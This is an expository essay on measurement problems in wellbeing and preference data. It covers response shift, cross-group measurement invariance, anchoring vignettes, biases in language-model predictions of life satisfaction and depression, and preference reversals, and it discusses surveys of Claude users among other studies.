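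Someone who has become unhappy may now rate her past life an 8, though she rated it a 6 at the time. She may be misremembering the past as better than it was, or she may have lowered her standards as life got harder, so that the same life now looks better to her. The size of the correction depends on how much of the gap comes from memory, and we can't tell that from the ratings alone.

Kaiser and Oswald found that a drop in someone's job satisfaction predicts that they will leave the job. If people reset their scales completely every year, the drop wouldn't predict this. But their scales could still drift slowly over decades, which is much harder to rule out.

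### When a changed priority is a real change

In *Abandoning the Language of "Response Shift"* (2010), Peter Ubel, Yvette Peeters and Dylan Smith argued that researchers should stop using the term because it lumps together recalibration, which is a measurement error, and real changes in people's quality of life.

Suppose the nurse would rate her career 4 and her family life 8. In January, her career counts for 70% of her judgement of her life and her family for 30%, so her life satisfaction is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2. After her mother's illness, the weights swap and her satisfaction becomes 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8. Her job and family life have not changed, but she is more satisfied with her life by her own standards. An analyst who subtracted the 1.6 points as a correction would remove a real gain.

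The hospital that employs her would be wrong to treat the same 1.6 points as evidence that working conditions had improved. Vanier and colleagues count change as response shift only when the intended construct doesn't explain it. Her new priorities are therefore part of what changed if the construct is her satisfaction with life by her own standards, but a source of error if it is the quality of her job.

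This answers much of Ubel's objection, but only for researchers who decide beforehand what they are measuring. In a factor model, a change in sensitivity counts as reprioritisation whatever the researchers intended to measure. Carlier and colleagues leave open whether the shifts they found were a bias in evaluating treatment or an intended effect of it. The hardest cases involve what philosophers call adaptive preferences, where people come to want less because they have fewer options.

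### Why Claude users rated themselves less capable

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of Claude users, shows how hard it can be to interpret a change in self-ratings. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), 2,192 people answered a survey in March and 624 of them (28%) answered again in September. They rated their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese press summary of the study, reports that this smaller group's average capability rating fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, while the other three ratings didn't change significantly.

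A fall of 0.09 is small enough that a change of standards could explain it. Recalibration typically shifts scores by 0.22 standard deviations, so the fall would exceed that only if the capability score's standard deviation were below about 0.41, which would be narrow for a five-point scale. This doesn't show that standards did change, and at least three other explanations are worth considering.

People's skills may really have declined. Anthropic also interviewed 535 users about their abilities, and 15% described at least one skill that had got worse, such as coding, independent thinking, close reading or memory. People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to report this, at 25%, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. Their rating of their own capability also fell the most, by 0.27, three times the overall fall.

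However, people who reported a declining skill didn't rate their overall capability significantly lower than others rated theirs. Anthropic also found no evidence that changes in how much people used Claude explained the fall. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) reports that people whose use had increased rated themselves slightly more capable, if anything. This counts against the idea that using Claude more reduces skill, but Anthropic didn't test anyone's skills, and message counts can't distinguish people who learn from Claude from people who hand over their work to it.

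Another reading is that people were still learning but felt they were learning more slowly. Anthropic favours this explanation for the largest fall, 0.12 points, which was in agreement with a statement about building new skills and knowledge. Someone who learned a lot in the winter and a little in the summer has become more capable, but could honestly agree less strongly with the statement in September.

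A second statement, about taking on bigger challenges than a year ago, has a comparison point that depends on when people answer. In March people compared themselves with March 2025, and in September with September 2025. A programmer who moved on to much harder projects in the summer of 2025 and stayed at that level would agree strongly in March and less strongly in September, without losing skill or changing standards. The average was already above 4, so many people also had little or no room to report further improvement.

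Slower progress probably doesn't explain the whole fall. The press summary also lists two statements that aren't about growth, one on confidence in the quality of one's work and one on working well with others. If these four statements make up the capability score equally, their falls must add up to 0.36. The statement about new skills fell by 0.12, and the one about bigger challenges can't have fallen by more than that, so the other two must have fallen by an average of at least 0.06.

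The lower scores may instead reflect higher standards. Anthropic points out that many young people start school or a new job in September. A student who was the best programmer in her town may rate herself lower once she sits next to better ones. Claude could have the same effect, since a person's own first draft may seem slower and clumsier after six months of seeing what Claude produces in seconds. People may also answer less generously the second time they see a survey, though the other scores should probably have fallen too if that were the cause.

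Finally, people may have started to count the AI's abilities as their own. Anthropic suggests this is one reason people who had handed over a skill, or felt it slipping, still rated themselves as capable as anyone else. In the interviews, 69% of descriptions of newly gained skills involved relying on AI, compared with 39% of descriptions of improved existing skills. It would be reconceptualisation if people now use "I can build an app" to mean "I can build an app with Claude".

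This would raise capability ratings, so it can't explain why they fell. But it could hide a larger loss. If people's unaided ability had fallen by 0.3 points and they had credited themselves with 0.2 points of Claude's ability, their ratings would have fallen by only 0.1.

### The correction for people who rate everything high

Anthropic adjusted for one answering habit, but the adjustment doesn't help with the fall in capability. It concerned intentional use, meaning how far people felt they used AI deliberately and were in control of it. People who scored higher on intentional use also gave higher ratings for self-knowledge (a correlation of 0.36), relationships (0.29), capability (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17).

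Some people rate everything about themselves generously, and that alone can create correlations like these. If this habit accounts for 15% of the variation in each of two otherwise unrelated scores, the scores will correlate at 0.15. 虎嗅网 reports that after Anthropic adjusted for the habit, the correlations with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, but those with capability and life satisfaction weakened.

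A stable habit affects the March and September ratings equally, so it can't explain the difference between them. Only a change in the habit could contribute to that difference, and such a change is a kind of response shift.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful addition would be a test of what people can do, with and without AI, in both months. Anthropic could also ask people to rate the same anonymous piece of work twice, six months apart. Lower ratings in September would suggest that their standards had become stricter.

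| Explanation | Test scores without AI | Other expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Skills declined | Fall | People rate the anonymous work about the same |
| Progress felt slower | Hold steady or rise | Ratings fall mainly on statements about growth |
| Standards rose | Hold steady or rise | People rate the anonymous work lower |
| People counted the AI's abilities as their own | Hold steady or fall | Ratings drop when the question specifies "without AI" |

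Different explanations could apply to different people. The average could also hide a beginner who gained a skill and an expert who lost one. Interviewees mentioned writing code line by line 125 times. In 31% of those mentions they described it as a new skill, in 32% as something they had handed to AI, and in 17% as a skill that was getting worse.

Simpler checks would be less conclusive. Anthropic could have asked people in September to re-rate their capability in March. If they had rated it 4.0 instead of the original 4.21, the fall of 0.09 would have become a gain of 0.12. But people who believe AI has made them better at their work would tend to remember themselves as less capable in March, whether or not they had improved. A factor model could show whether one capability statement had changed relative to the others, but not whether people had become stricter about all of them.

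Critics have also objected to Anthropic's choice of questions. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, told Al Jazeera that the company could fairly easily have used validated measures instead of writing its own, Faisal reports. Validated measures would have made the results easier to compare with other studies, but they wouldn't have prevented response shift, which researchers have repeatedly found in answers to well-established health questionnaires.

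A comparison group would help more, because Anthropic surveyed only Claude users and so couldn't separate the effect of AI from seasonal effects in September. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) included such a group in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (a standardised effect of about 0.1), and the difference remained two weeks after people had resumed using AI.

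Random assignment balances out the season, new jobs and the effect of seeing a survey for the first time, but not a response shift that the treatment itself causes. Two weeks without AI could change what people mean by "lonely", just as Howard's participants seem to have changed what they meant by "dogmatic". In Zhao and colleagues' study, people in the 14-day group also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. This strengthens the evidence from the loneliness ratings, because a person's idea of what counts as lonely can change much more easily than their count of the people they met.

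## Measurement invariance: when equal scores mean different things in different groups

The nurse's idea of what counts as a 6 can change between March and September, and two people can also disagree about it on the same day. Personal differences roughly cancel out in a large survey, but not differences shared by a whole group, for instance because its members speak the same language or grew up where calling your life excellent sounds boastful.

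Measurement invariance means that people with the same level of a construct give the same answers on average, whatever their group. Without it, a company can treat groups unequally even when it applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose groups A and B have equal wellbeing, but people in B habitually answer a point lower on a 0 to 10 check-in. A averages 6 and B averages 5, both with a standard deviation of 2, and the company flags scores below 4. If scores follow a bell curve, it flags 16% of A and 31% of B. Nearly half of the people flagged in B would not have been flagged if they had used the scale as people in A do.

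### What has to be the same

In the measurement equation (answer = starting point + sensitivity × true level + noise), the starting point τ, the sensitivity λ and the amount of noise can all differ between groups. Researchers test for these differences in a fixed order, and each level of invariance adds a requirement to those of the previous level.

| Level | What every group must share | What researchers can then compare |
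|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which construct | The structure of the questionnaire, but no scores |
| Metric | Also the sensitivities (λ) | How strongly the construct is related to other things |
| Scalar | Also the starting points (τ) | Group averages |
| Strict | Also the amount of noise | The spread of scores and the share beyond a cut-off |

Configural invariance fails if, for example, tiredness accompanies low mood in one group but mostly reflects shift work in another. With metric invariance, one extra unit of true wellbeing raises the answer by the same amount in both groups. A company can then ask whether loneliness is more strongly related to wellbeing in Brazil than in Japan, because shifting everyone's answers in one country by a constant doesn't affect that relationship.

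Comparing two groups' average answers also requires equal starting points because, as with change over time, a difference in averages can come from starting points as well as true levels. In the example, the true levels are equal, so the whole one-point difference comes from the starting points. The share of a group that a cut-off flags also depends on how noisy the group's answers are. If A and B both averaged 6 but noisier answers raised B's standard deviation to 2.5, the company would flag 21% of B and still 16% of A.

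When only a few items work differently across groups, researchers can let those items' starting points differ and compare the groups through the remaining "anchor" items. This approach, called partial invariance, supports comparisons of the true levels that the model estimates, but a company that adds up all the items still gets a biased total.

### The usual test

Researchers fit a model to all the groups at once, then force the sensitivities to be equal across groups, then the starting points, and check how much worse the model fits each time. A standard significance test is of little use in a large sample because it detects even trivial differences, so most researchers look at the change in two indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) is close to 1 when the model reproduces the correlations among the items well. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining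 misfit, allowing for the model's complexity, and is close to 0 when the fit is good.

By the usual rule of thumb, invariance fails at a step if CFI drops by more than 0.01 or RMSEA rises by more than 0.015. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* (Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues, 2017) notes that the simulations behind these limits compared only two groups. Some researchers allow larger changes at the metric step when they compare many groups.

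Passing the test doesn't prove that groups use the scale identically. As with response shift, the test can miss a group that is stricter about every item. It also requires more than one question, so the nurse's 0 to 10 card could be badly biased between countries and nobody could tell from the answers.

### Life satisfaction in 65 nations

Swami, Stieger and colleagues (2025), in *Life satisfaction around the world*, tested the five-item Satisfaction With Life Scale on 56,968 adults in 65 nations and 40 languages. Six nations contributed samples in more than one language, which made 72 national groups. The scale had the same structure everywhere. The next two steps produced these drops in CFI:

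| Groups compared | Drop with equal sensitivities | Further drop with equal starting points |
|---|---|---|
| 72 national groups | 0.022 | 0.108 |
| 40 languages | 0.015 | 0.087 |
| Gender identities | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Age groups | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The team allowed model fit to drop by about 0.02 at the metric step and 0.01 at the scalar step. By these limits, metric invariance held across languages and very nearly held across nations, but scalar invariance failed by a wide margin across both. Scalar invariance did hold across gender and age groups, so the team could compare average scores between genders. People who described their gender in another way were 0.59 standard deviations less satisfied than women, although there were only 346 of them.

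To compare nations, the researchers settled for partial invariance. They dropped Iraq, Nigeria and the Arabic-language sample from the United Arab Emirates. They then held the intercepts of "In most ways, my life is close to my ideal" and "I am satisfied with my life" equal across groups, and let those of the other three items differ. This fitted the data much better, but CFI still fell by 0.014 and RMSEA rose by 0.029 compared with the metric model. Both changes exceeded the researchers' own limits for the scalar step, which supports their advice to treat the national rankings with caution.

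The most troublesome statement was "The conditions of my life are excellent". "Excellent" may be hard to translate, and people may disagree about whether a satisfying life has to be excellent. Swami and colleagues also cite interviews in which Germans linked life satisfaction to basic needs such as a place to live, while Chinese participants spoke of good living conditions such as a high income. If people understand life satisfaction differently, a better translation won't make their scores comparable.

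Language also seemed to matter within countries. Scalar invariance failed in all six nations that used more than one language, though it nearly held in Canada, China and India. This is weak evidence about language itself, because the samples differed in other ways. Canadians who answered in English averaged 25 years of age and used a 5-point scale by mistake, while those who answered in French averaged 38 and used the intended 7-point scale.

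Smaller studies have also mostly failed to support comparing average scores between nations. In a review that Swami and colleagues cite, 10 of 11 such comparisons reached only configural or metric invariance. The reassuring result for age may not hold everywhere either. *Measurement Invariance and Construct Validity of the Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*, a study of 1,073 volunteers in Ho Chi Minh City, found that scalar invariance held for gender and education but was very poor for age.

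### The PHQ-9 across ethnic groups, languages and sexes

The PHQ-9 is more consistent across groups. Galenkamp and colleagues tested it on 23,182 people in Amsterdam of Dutch, South-Asian Surinamese, African Surinamese, Ghanaian, Turkish and Moroccan origin. It reached strict invariance across these groups among both men and women, and CFI fell by no more than 0.006 at any step. Invariance also held between men and women, and between the Dutch version and both the Turkish and English versions.

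The groups' scores differed greatly. Among women, 26% of those of Turkish origin scored 10 or more, compared with 8.5% of those of Dutch origin. The team concludes that such gaps reflect true differences in depressive symptoms. A company that adjusted its scores until every group had the same average could hide a real problem.

But the test can't exclude a general tendency to report every symptom more readily. Diagnostic interviews offer some support. In an earlier study that Galenkamp and colleagues cite, interviewers found depressive disorders in 4% of people of Dutch origin, 7% of those of Moroccan origin and 15% of those of Turkish origin. But another team found that five of that interview's questions worked differently for people of Turkish and Dutch origin. Only 28% of the people invited to the Amsterdam study took part, and people with the poorest Dutch may be missing from the sample.

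Elsewhere, invariance has mostly held. *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* analysed 30,449 people in Peru and found invariance across almost all demographic groups, including men and women. *Measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire-9 depression scale* used another nationally representative sample and found scalar invariance for age but not for sex or marital status, where CFI dropped by 0.012 and 0.016 respectively. Letting the intercept of the sleep item differ between men and women was enough to reach partial invariance.

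Those two failures were narrow, and CFI doesn't show how much they matter. If equally depressed men and women differed by 0.2 points on the sleep item, their totals would differ by 0.2 points out of 27, which would affect few screening decisions. A company should therefore convert any failure into points on the scale, and then into the number of people it would put on the wrong side of the company's cut-off.

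### Whether a failed test matters

*Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences* argues that researchers can't treat a difference between group averages as real unless they are sure the scale works the same way in every group. Almost no comparison of life satisfaction across many countries would meet this strict standard. Swami and colleagues say full scalar invariance is often an unrealistic goal when there are many groups.

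Christian Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that methodologists overstate the problem. In a country where nearly everyone answers 6 or 7 on a 7-point scale, they argued, the answers vary little, so the correlations between items weaken. The model then estimates different sensitivities for different countries even if people everywhere understand the items in the same way. Welzel and colleagues also found that scales of values that failed invariance tests were still related to other features of countries as theory would predict.

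The psychologists David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner made a related complaint in 2024 that invariance tests have become a hurdle for cross-cultural research, even though failing them often has little practical consequence.

Bart Meuleman and colleagues replied to Welzel's team in 2022, pointing out that researchers can use models designed for ordered answer categories, which allow for the ends of a scale. Galenkamp and colleagues used such a model for the PHQ-9. Swami and colleagues had planned to, but couldn't because some of their samples had five answer options and others seven. The arithmetical objection therefore applies more to the life-satisfaction results than to the PHQ-9 results.

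Meuleman and colleagues also objected that checking a scale against other features of countries already assumes that its scores are comparable. Both sides can have a point. Suppose countries' true average wellbeing correlates at 0.80 with national income, and each country's answers also contain a bias that is unrelated to income and has half the standard deviation of true wellbeing. The observed correlation would still be 0.72, so a researcher would reach much the same conclusion. But if people in poorer countries tend to answer low out of habit, the bias would increase the correlation, and a researcher could miss the mistake because the correlation would have the expected size and direction.

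The critics' case is strongest for broad patterns across many countries, and it gives little support to a cut-off that a company applies to individuals. In the opening example, a one-point bias (half a standard deviation) nearly doubles the share of group B that the company flags, even if national averages track national income closely.

### Anchoring vignettes

One way to detect a shift in all of a group's answers is to have everyone also rate the same imaginary person, described in a short "anchoring vignette", on the scale they use for themselves. A vignette for a check-in on life satisfaction might read: "Maria has a steady job that she finds dull. She sleeps badly and sees her friends twice a month. How satisfied is she with her life?"

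Suppose group A gives Maria an average of 5 and group B gives her 4. Both groups are rating the same person, so the company can attribute the one-point difference to how they use the scale. Each group rates itself one point above Maria (6 − 5 in A and 5 − 4 in B). Adding one point to B's answers raises its average to 6 and lowers the share flagged to 16%. If both groups had given Maria 5, no correction would be needed, and the gap between their own ratings would look real.

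The method also works for individuals. If the nurse rates herself 6 and Maria 7, while another user rates himself 5 and Maria 4, he counts as more satisfied despite his lower number. With several vignettes, researchers can rank each person's own life among those of the vignette characters. Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in a 2004 paper that asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. The Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher, yet about 40% of them placed themselves below a vignette character who had no say at all.

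The correction depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale for Maria as they use it for themselves. It fails if the nurse is stricter with herself than with strangers. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands Maria's situation in the same way, even if they rate it differently. The interviews in Germany and China suggest how this second assumption could fail. Someone who associates satisfaction with having a secure home may think Maria is doing well, while someone who associates it with a high income may not. Subtracting their ratings of Maria would then treat a disagreement about what makes life satisfying as a difference in how they use the scale.

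Vignettes are also more useful for groups than for individuals, because one person's rating of Maria adds noise to that person's correction. In a survey of thousands, this noise averages out and the company can apply one correction to each group.

### Language models and national differences

A model that estimates wellbeing without asking for a rating avoids differences in how people use the scale, but it can have its own biases between groups. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B on data from 64,000 people in the World Values Survey, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. The models predicted each person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10, using a profile that included country, income, health, employment and sense of freedom.

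The models' average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression. The regression had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it, but not the language models, to 80% of the same survey. All the methods made their largest errors for people with low life satisfaction, the people a company would most want to find, and the language models did especially badly with them.

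The researchers then compared countries after adjusting for differences in income, health and other characteristics. In people's own answers, the countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. In the models' predictions, most were within half a point of the United States. The models missed the high satisfaction of Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians, and made Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe look only slightly below average.

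All four models also overestimated how strongly unemployment and poor health are associated with lower life satisfaction, and all but Claude overestimated the benefit of education. All four gave too little weight to income and to people's sense of freedom. Income is more strongly related to life satisfaction in less developed countries, but the models applied nearly the same relationship everywhere. In terms of the measurement equation, they missed real differences between countries in both levels and slopes.

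Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the models learned mostly from text about richer countries and that they generalise from similar wording. To test the second idea, they gave the models fabricated research papers linking invented traits, such as having a dinosaur companion, to life satisfaction. GPT, Gemma and LLaMA extended the made-up effects to similarly worded traits that were not in the papers.

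The team also told Claude that life satisfaction in Sub-Saharan countries is typically lower than elsewhere. This reduced its errors there but didn't remove them, and it also changed predictions for other regions. A developer who corrects one group's estimates this way needs to recheck the estimates for other groups.

Some of the models' apparent error may come from the survey, since the researchers judged the predictions against each person's reply to a single question. If Mexicans answer a point higher than equally satisfied Ethiopians, a model that estimated true satisfaction perfectly would seem to understate the difference between them. The study shows that the models failed to predict what people in different countries would report, but not how much of that failure concerned their wellbeing.

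### Newer models

Powdthavee's *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (September 2026) reports a similar test of six models newer than the 2025 ones, using data on 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Plus. The question this time was how much life satisfaction varies among people with similar incomes. The standard deviation within income groups averaged 2.17 points in people's own answers but 0.86 to 1.64 in the models' predictions, so the predictions varied 24% to 60% less.

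A profile leaves out much of what makes people satisfied, so good predictions should vary less than the answers do. If profiles explained a quarter of the variance in the answers, the best possible predictions would have half the standard deviation. But a company can't apply a survey's cut-off to such predictions. With an average of 7 and a cut-off of 4, the answers' standard deviation of 2.17 would put about 8% of people below the cut-off. Claude's 0.90 would put fewer than 1 in 2,000 there.

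People with low incomes differ more from each other in life satisfaction than people with middle incomes do, and all six newer models predicted this. When Powdthavee removed income from the profiles that Claude read, the pattern hardly changed, so Claude could evidently infer income from the rest of the profile. These results are encouraging for comparisons between income groups, but the study didn't test whether the models still understate differences between countries.

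*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested how well two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, reproduce national differences on 42 questions from a survey of 30 European countries. When the prompt gave Qwen only a person's gender, age and birth year, its simulated national averages were unrelated to the real ones, with a median correlation of −0.03. Adding the country's name raised this to 0.52. Adding more personal details did not consistently improve the results, and the models could barely tell apart people from the same country. Averaging the real answers from neighbouring countries gave more accurate national levels than either model.

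An assistant that worked this way would give a Portuguese user roughly what it took to be the Portuguese average, whatever else it knew about her. Larger models may do better. Writing to a model in the user's own language isn't a dependable remedy. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that this can make simulated answers more accurate for the people concerned but doesn't consistently reduce representational inequality between countries.

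### Depression classifiers across languages and racial groups

Models that read what people write can also apply different standards to different groups. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B the same social media posts in English and in Chinese translation, with instructions in the matching language. The models rated the depression in each post as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. GPT-4o's ratings were correct about 45% of the time in English and 43% in Chinese, so a company that checked only accuracy would see little difference.

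However, the errors went in different directions in the two languages. GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the numbers were 46 and 17. GPT-4o also overestimated severity more often in English, which suggests that its threshold for calling a post severe was higher in Chinese. This is analogous to a failure of scalar invariance, because the same content gets systematically lower scores in Chinese.

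Because the posts were translations, the study isolates the effect of language but doesn't show how well the models work on posts written by Chinese speakers. Some people also express distress more through physical complaints than through sadness, so a classifier trained on other people's writing might miss their distress.

A classifier can also fail because the cues it relies on hardly track depression in some groups. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) collected Facebook posts and PHQ-9 scores from 868 English speakers in the United States, half of them Black and half White, with similar ages and genders. They trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from word use and topics. The predictions of a model trained on White participants' posts correlated at 0.39 with the scores of other White participants, but at only 0.13 with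 those of Black participants. Squared, these correlations mean that the model accounted for about 15% of the variation in one group and under 2% in the other.

Training the model on Black participants' posts didn't help. The resulting model reached 0.13 for Black participants and, surprisingly, 0.20 for White participants. A version based on BERT, an older language model, showed the same pattern. More depressed White participants used "I" and "me" more often and wrote more about feeling worthless or like outsiders, but these cues were unrelated to depression among Black participants. In the measurement equation, the cues' sensitivity to depression was close to zero for Black participants, so changing the threshold for Black users would not fix the classifier.

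Noisier PHQ-9 answers from Black participants are unlikely to explain the weaker correlation. A correlation shrinks with the square root of reliability, so noise alone would reduce it to a third only if reliability fell to about a ninth, for example from 0.9 to 0.1. Nothing in the evidence on the PHQ-9 suggests a difference nearly that large.

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in cues they didn't examine, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024) argues in a published reply, *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, that the setting is a more likely cause. Facebook posts are public, and people who face prejudice have extra reason to discuss their distress only in private. Newer models have also learned from far more text than BERT and may understand it better.

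This objection is reasonable and matters for assistants because people talk to them in private. Tieleman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between PHQ-9 scores and estimates from conversations with an AI therapy app, well above any that Rai's team found on Facebook. But a correlation can be high across all users and still be low in a minority group, so this result doesn't show whether the gap between groups disappears in private conversation.

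*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) tested a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, on transcripts of interviews about psychological distress. It detected depression better than an older model built on language embeddings, whose detection rates for White and Hispanic participants had differed by 71 percentage points. Differences between racial groups remained, and neither instructing GPT-4o-mini to treat everyone equally nor giving it more examples reliably reduced them. The sample is far too small to establish how large these differences are, because only nine African American and three Hispanic participants had depression. Detecting one more Hispanic case would raise that group's detection rate by 33 percentage points.

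## Preferences that are stated, revealed or formed while answering

A person can be depressed whether or not anybody asks, but a preference may form only when someone asks about it. A nurse may never have ranked a blunt email against a polite one until an assistant offers her both, and her ranking may then depend on how the assistant asks. So besides noise and bias, a company estimating her preferences faces the problem that she may have no fixed ranking for her answer to match.

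The word "preference" also has several meanings. A stated preference is what a person says she would choose. A revealed preference is the ranking her choices imply, assuming she picks what she ranks highest. An informed preference is the ranking she would have if she knew the relevant facts and thought them over. A second-order preference is a preference about her own preferences, an idea the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made well known in 1971.

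The nurse might say she wants to write her own emails but have the assistant write nearly all of them. She might change her mind if she learned her manager can tell. She might also wish she were less tempted to hand them over. All of this can be true at once, so an instruction to "follow the user's preferences" doesn't tell the assistant whether to write the next email.

### Two ways of asking, two rankings

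In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets paid almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

In one experiment, 173 students were shown pairs of bets, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot, and chose the one they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should want more money for it. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

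Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, but not far enough. The long shot's $16 prize is a much higher starting point than the safe bet's $4. On average, the students priced long shots at $3.56 more than they were worth and safe bets at 7 cents less. Choosing between two bets gives people no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more.

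These students were playing with imaginary money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people played with their own money. Among the favourable bets, players chose the safe bet 229 times, but then priced the long shot higher in 185 of those cases (81%). When they had chosen the long shot, they priced it higher in 90% of cases. Someone who saw only the prices could therefore have learned very little about which bets the players would choose.

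Asking again doesn't resolve the conflict. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times out of three, but had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Lichtenstein showed him that she could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 401, leaving him with neither bet and 149 points poorer. He conceded that his pattern of answers "ain't so good" and considered changing something. But he wouldn't lower his price for the long shot enough to remove the conflict, and he still preferred to play the safe bet. Both of his rankings would have passed a test of reliability, though they contradict each other.

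The effect also appears outside gambling. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) asked 500 people across three studies to compare treatments, one more effective and the other better for patients' quality of life. People gave more weight to effectiveness when they adjusted one option until it was as good as the other (a matching task) than when they chose between the treatments or rated them.

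Something similar can happen when people judge AI replies. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared the scores annotators gave to replies seen alone with those they gave to replies seen in pairs. The implied rankings disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of these disagreements may be ties that became slight preferences when the replies appeared side by side, but the study suggests that annotators also attended to different qualities in the two formats. A company that collects both thumbs ratings and side-by-side comparisons could get two different winners, and more data of either kind wouldn't show which one users "really" prefer.

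These findings don't show that people lack preferences. A committed vegetarian will turn down steak however the question is phrased. The way of asking matters most when the options are close in value and hard to compare, as two competent drafts of an email often are. Lichtenstein and Slovic built their pairs to be nearly equal in value, so a small influence could reverse the ranking.

### One usage record, two selves

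Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* why behaviour can also mislead. In their example, a party guest empties a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping somebody will take it away.

Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and, if it appeals, moves straight on to the next one. The reflective self thinks ahead, but controls the decision to leave only when the impulsive self has lost interest. Let v be the average value of an item to the reflective self, and W the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. After each item, the reflective self still has something to gain from continuing with probability q, and the impulsive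 self wants one more with probability p. Then

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first part of each formula covers the time when the reflective self is still gaining something. The second part covers the time after that, when the user gets nothing of value and loses W with every further item.

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, and a company tests two changes to its product:

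| Version | q | p | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| More worthwhile | 0.875 | 0 | 8 items | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 items | 2 |

Both changes lengthen sessions from five items to eight, but one raises the benefit by 60% and the other cuts it by 60%. A randomised test that records only session length would show the same result for both. If the company makes the product even more tempting, with p at five sixths, sessions reach ten items and the benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point the reflective self decides not to visit at all, so usage rises steadily and then drops to zero.

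An assistant that ends each reply by offering to do one more thing could produce either pattern. The offer might remind the nurse of a form she had forgotten, or it might keep her chatting when she had meant to go to bed.

In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self is right, which isn't obvious. Someone who plans an evening of self-improvement and spends it happily talking about football may have made a bad plan. Besides measuring session length, companies can see whether people come back, and they can ask them questions. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even small amounts of extra data could help a platform learn which kind of content it has. They show only that the same behaviour can come from opposite preferences, so a company needs some other evidence to interpret behavioural data.

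### Preferences shaped by a lack of options

A person can state the same preference every time she is asked, choose in line with it and fully endorse it, and it can still be a poor guide to what is good for her. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He called preferences formed this way adaptive, and distinguished this process, which people don't notice, from deliberately learning to want less, as someone might after a career-ending injury.

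The economist Amartya Sen saw the same process in poverty. He often cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, who were generally worse off. Sen thought the widows had come to regard poor health as normal. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no complaint about lacking clean water until a government programme taught them to expect better.

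Sen and Nussbaum concluded that governments should look at both how satisfied people are and what they are able to do and be, such as living in good health or moving about safely. Nussbaum proposed a list of such capabilities. Her critics object that a list lets outsiders overrule people who may have sensibly settled for less in bad circumstances. For example, a woman who says she is content with little may know exactly what she would lose by protesting.

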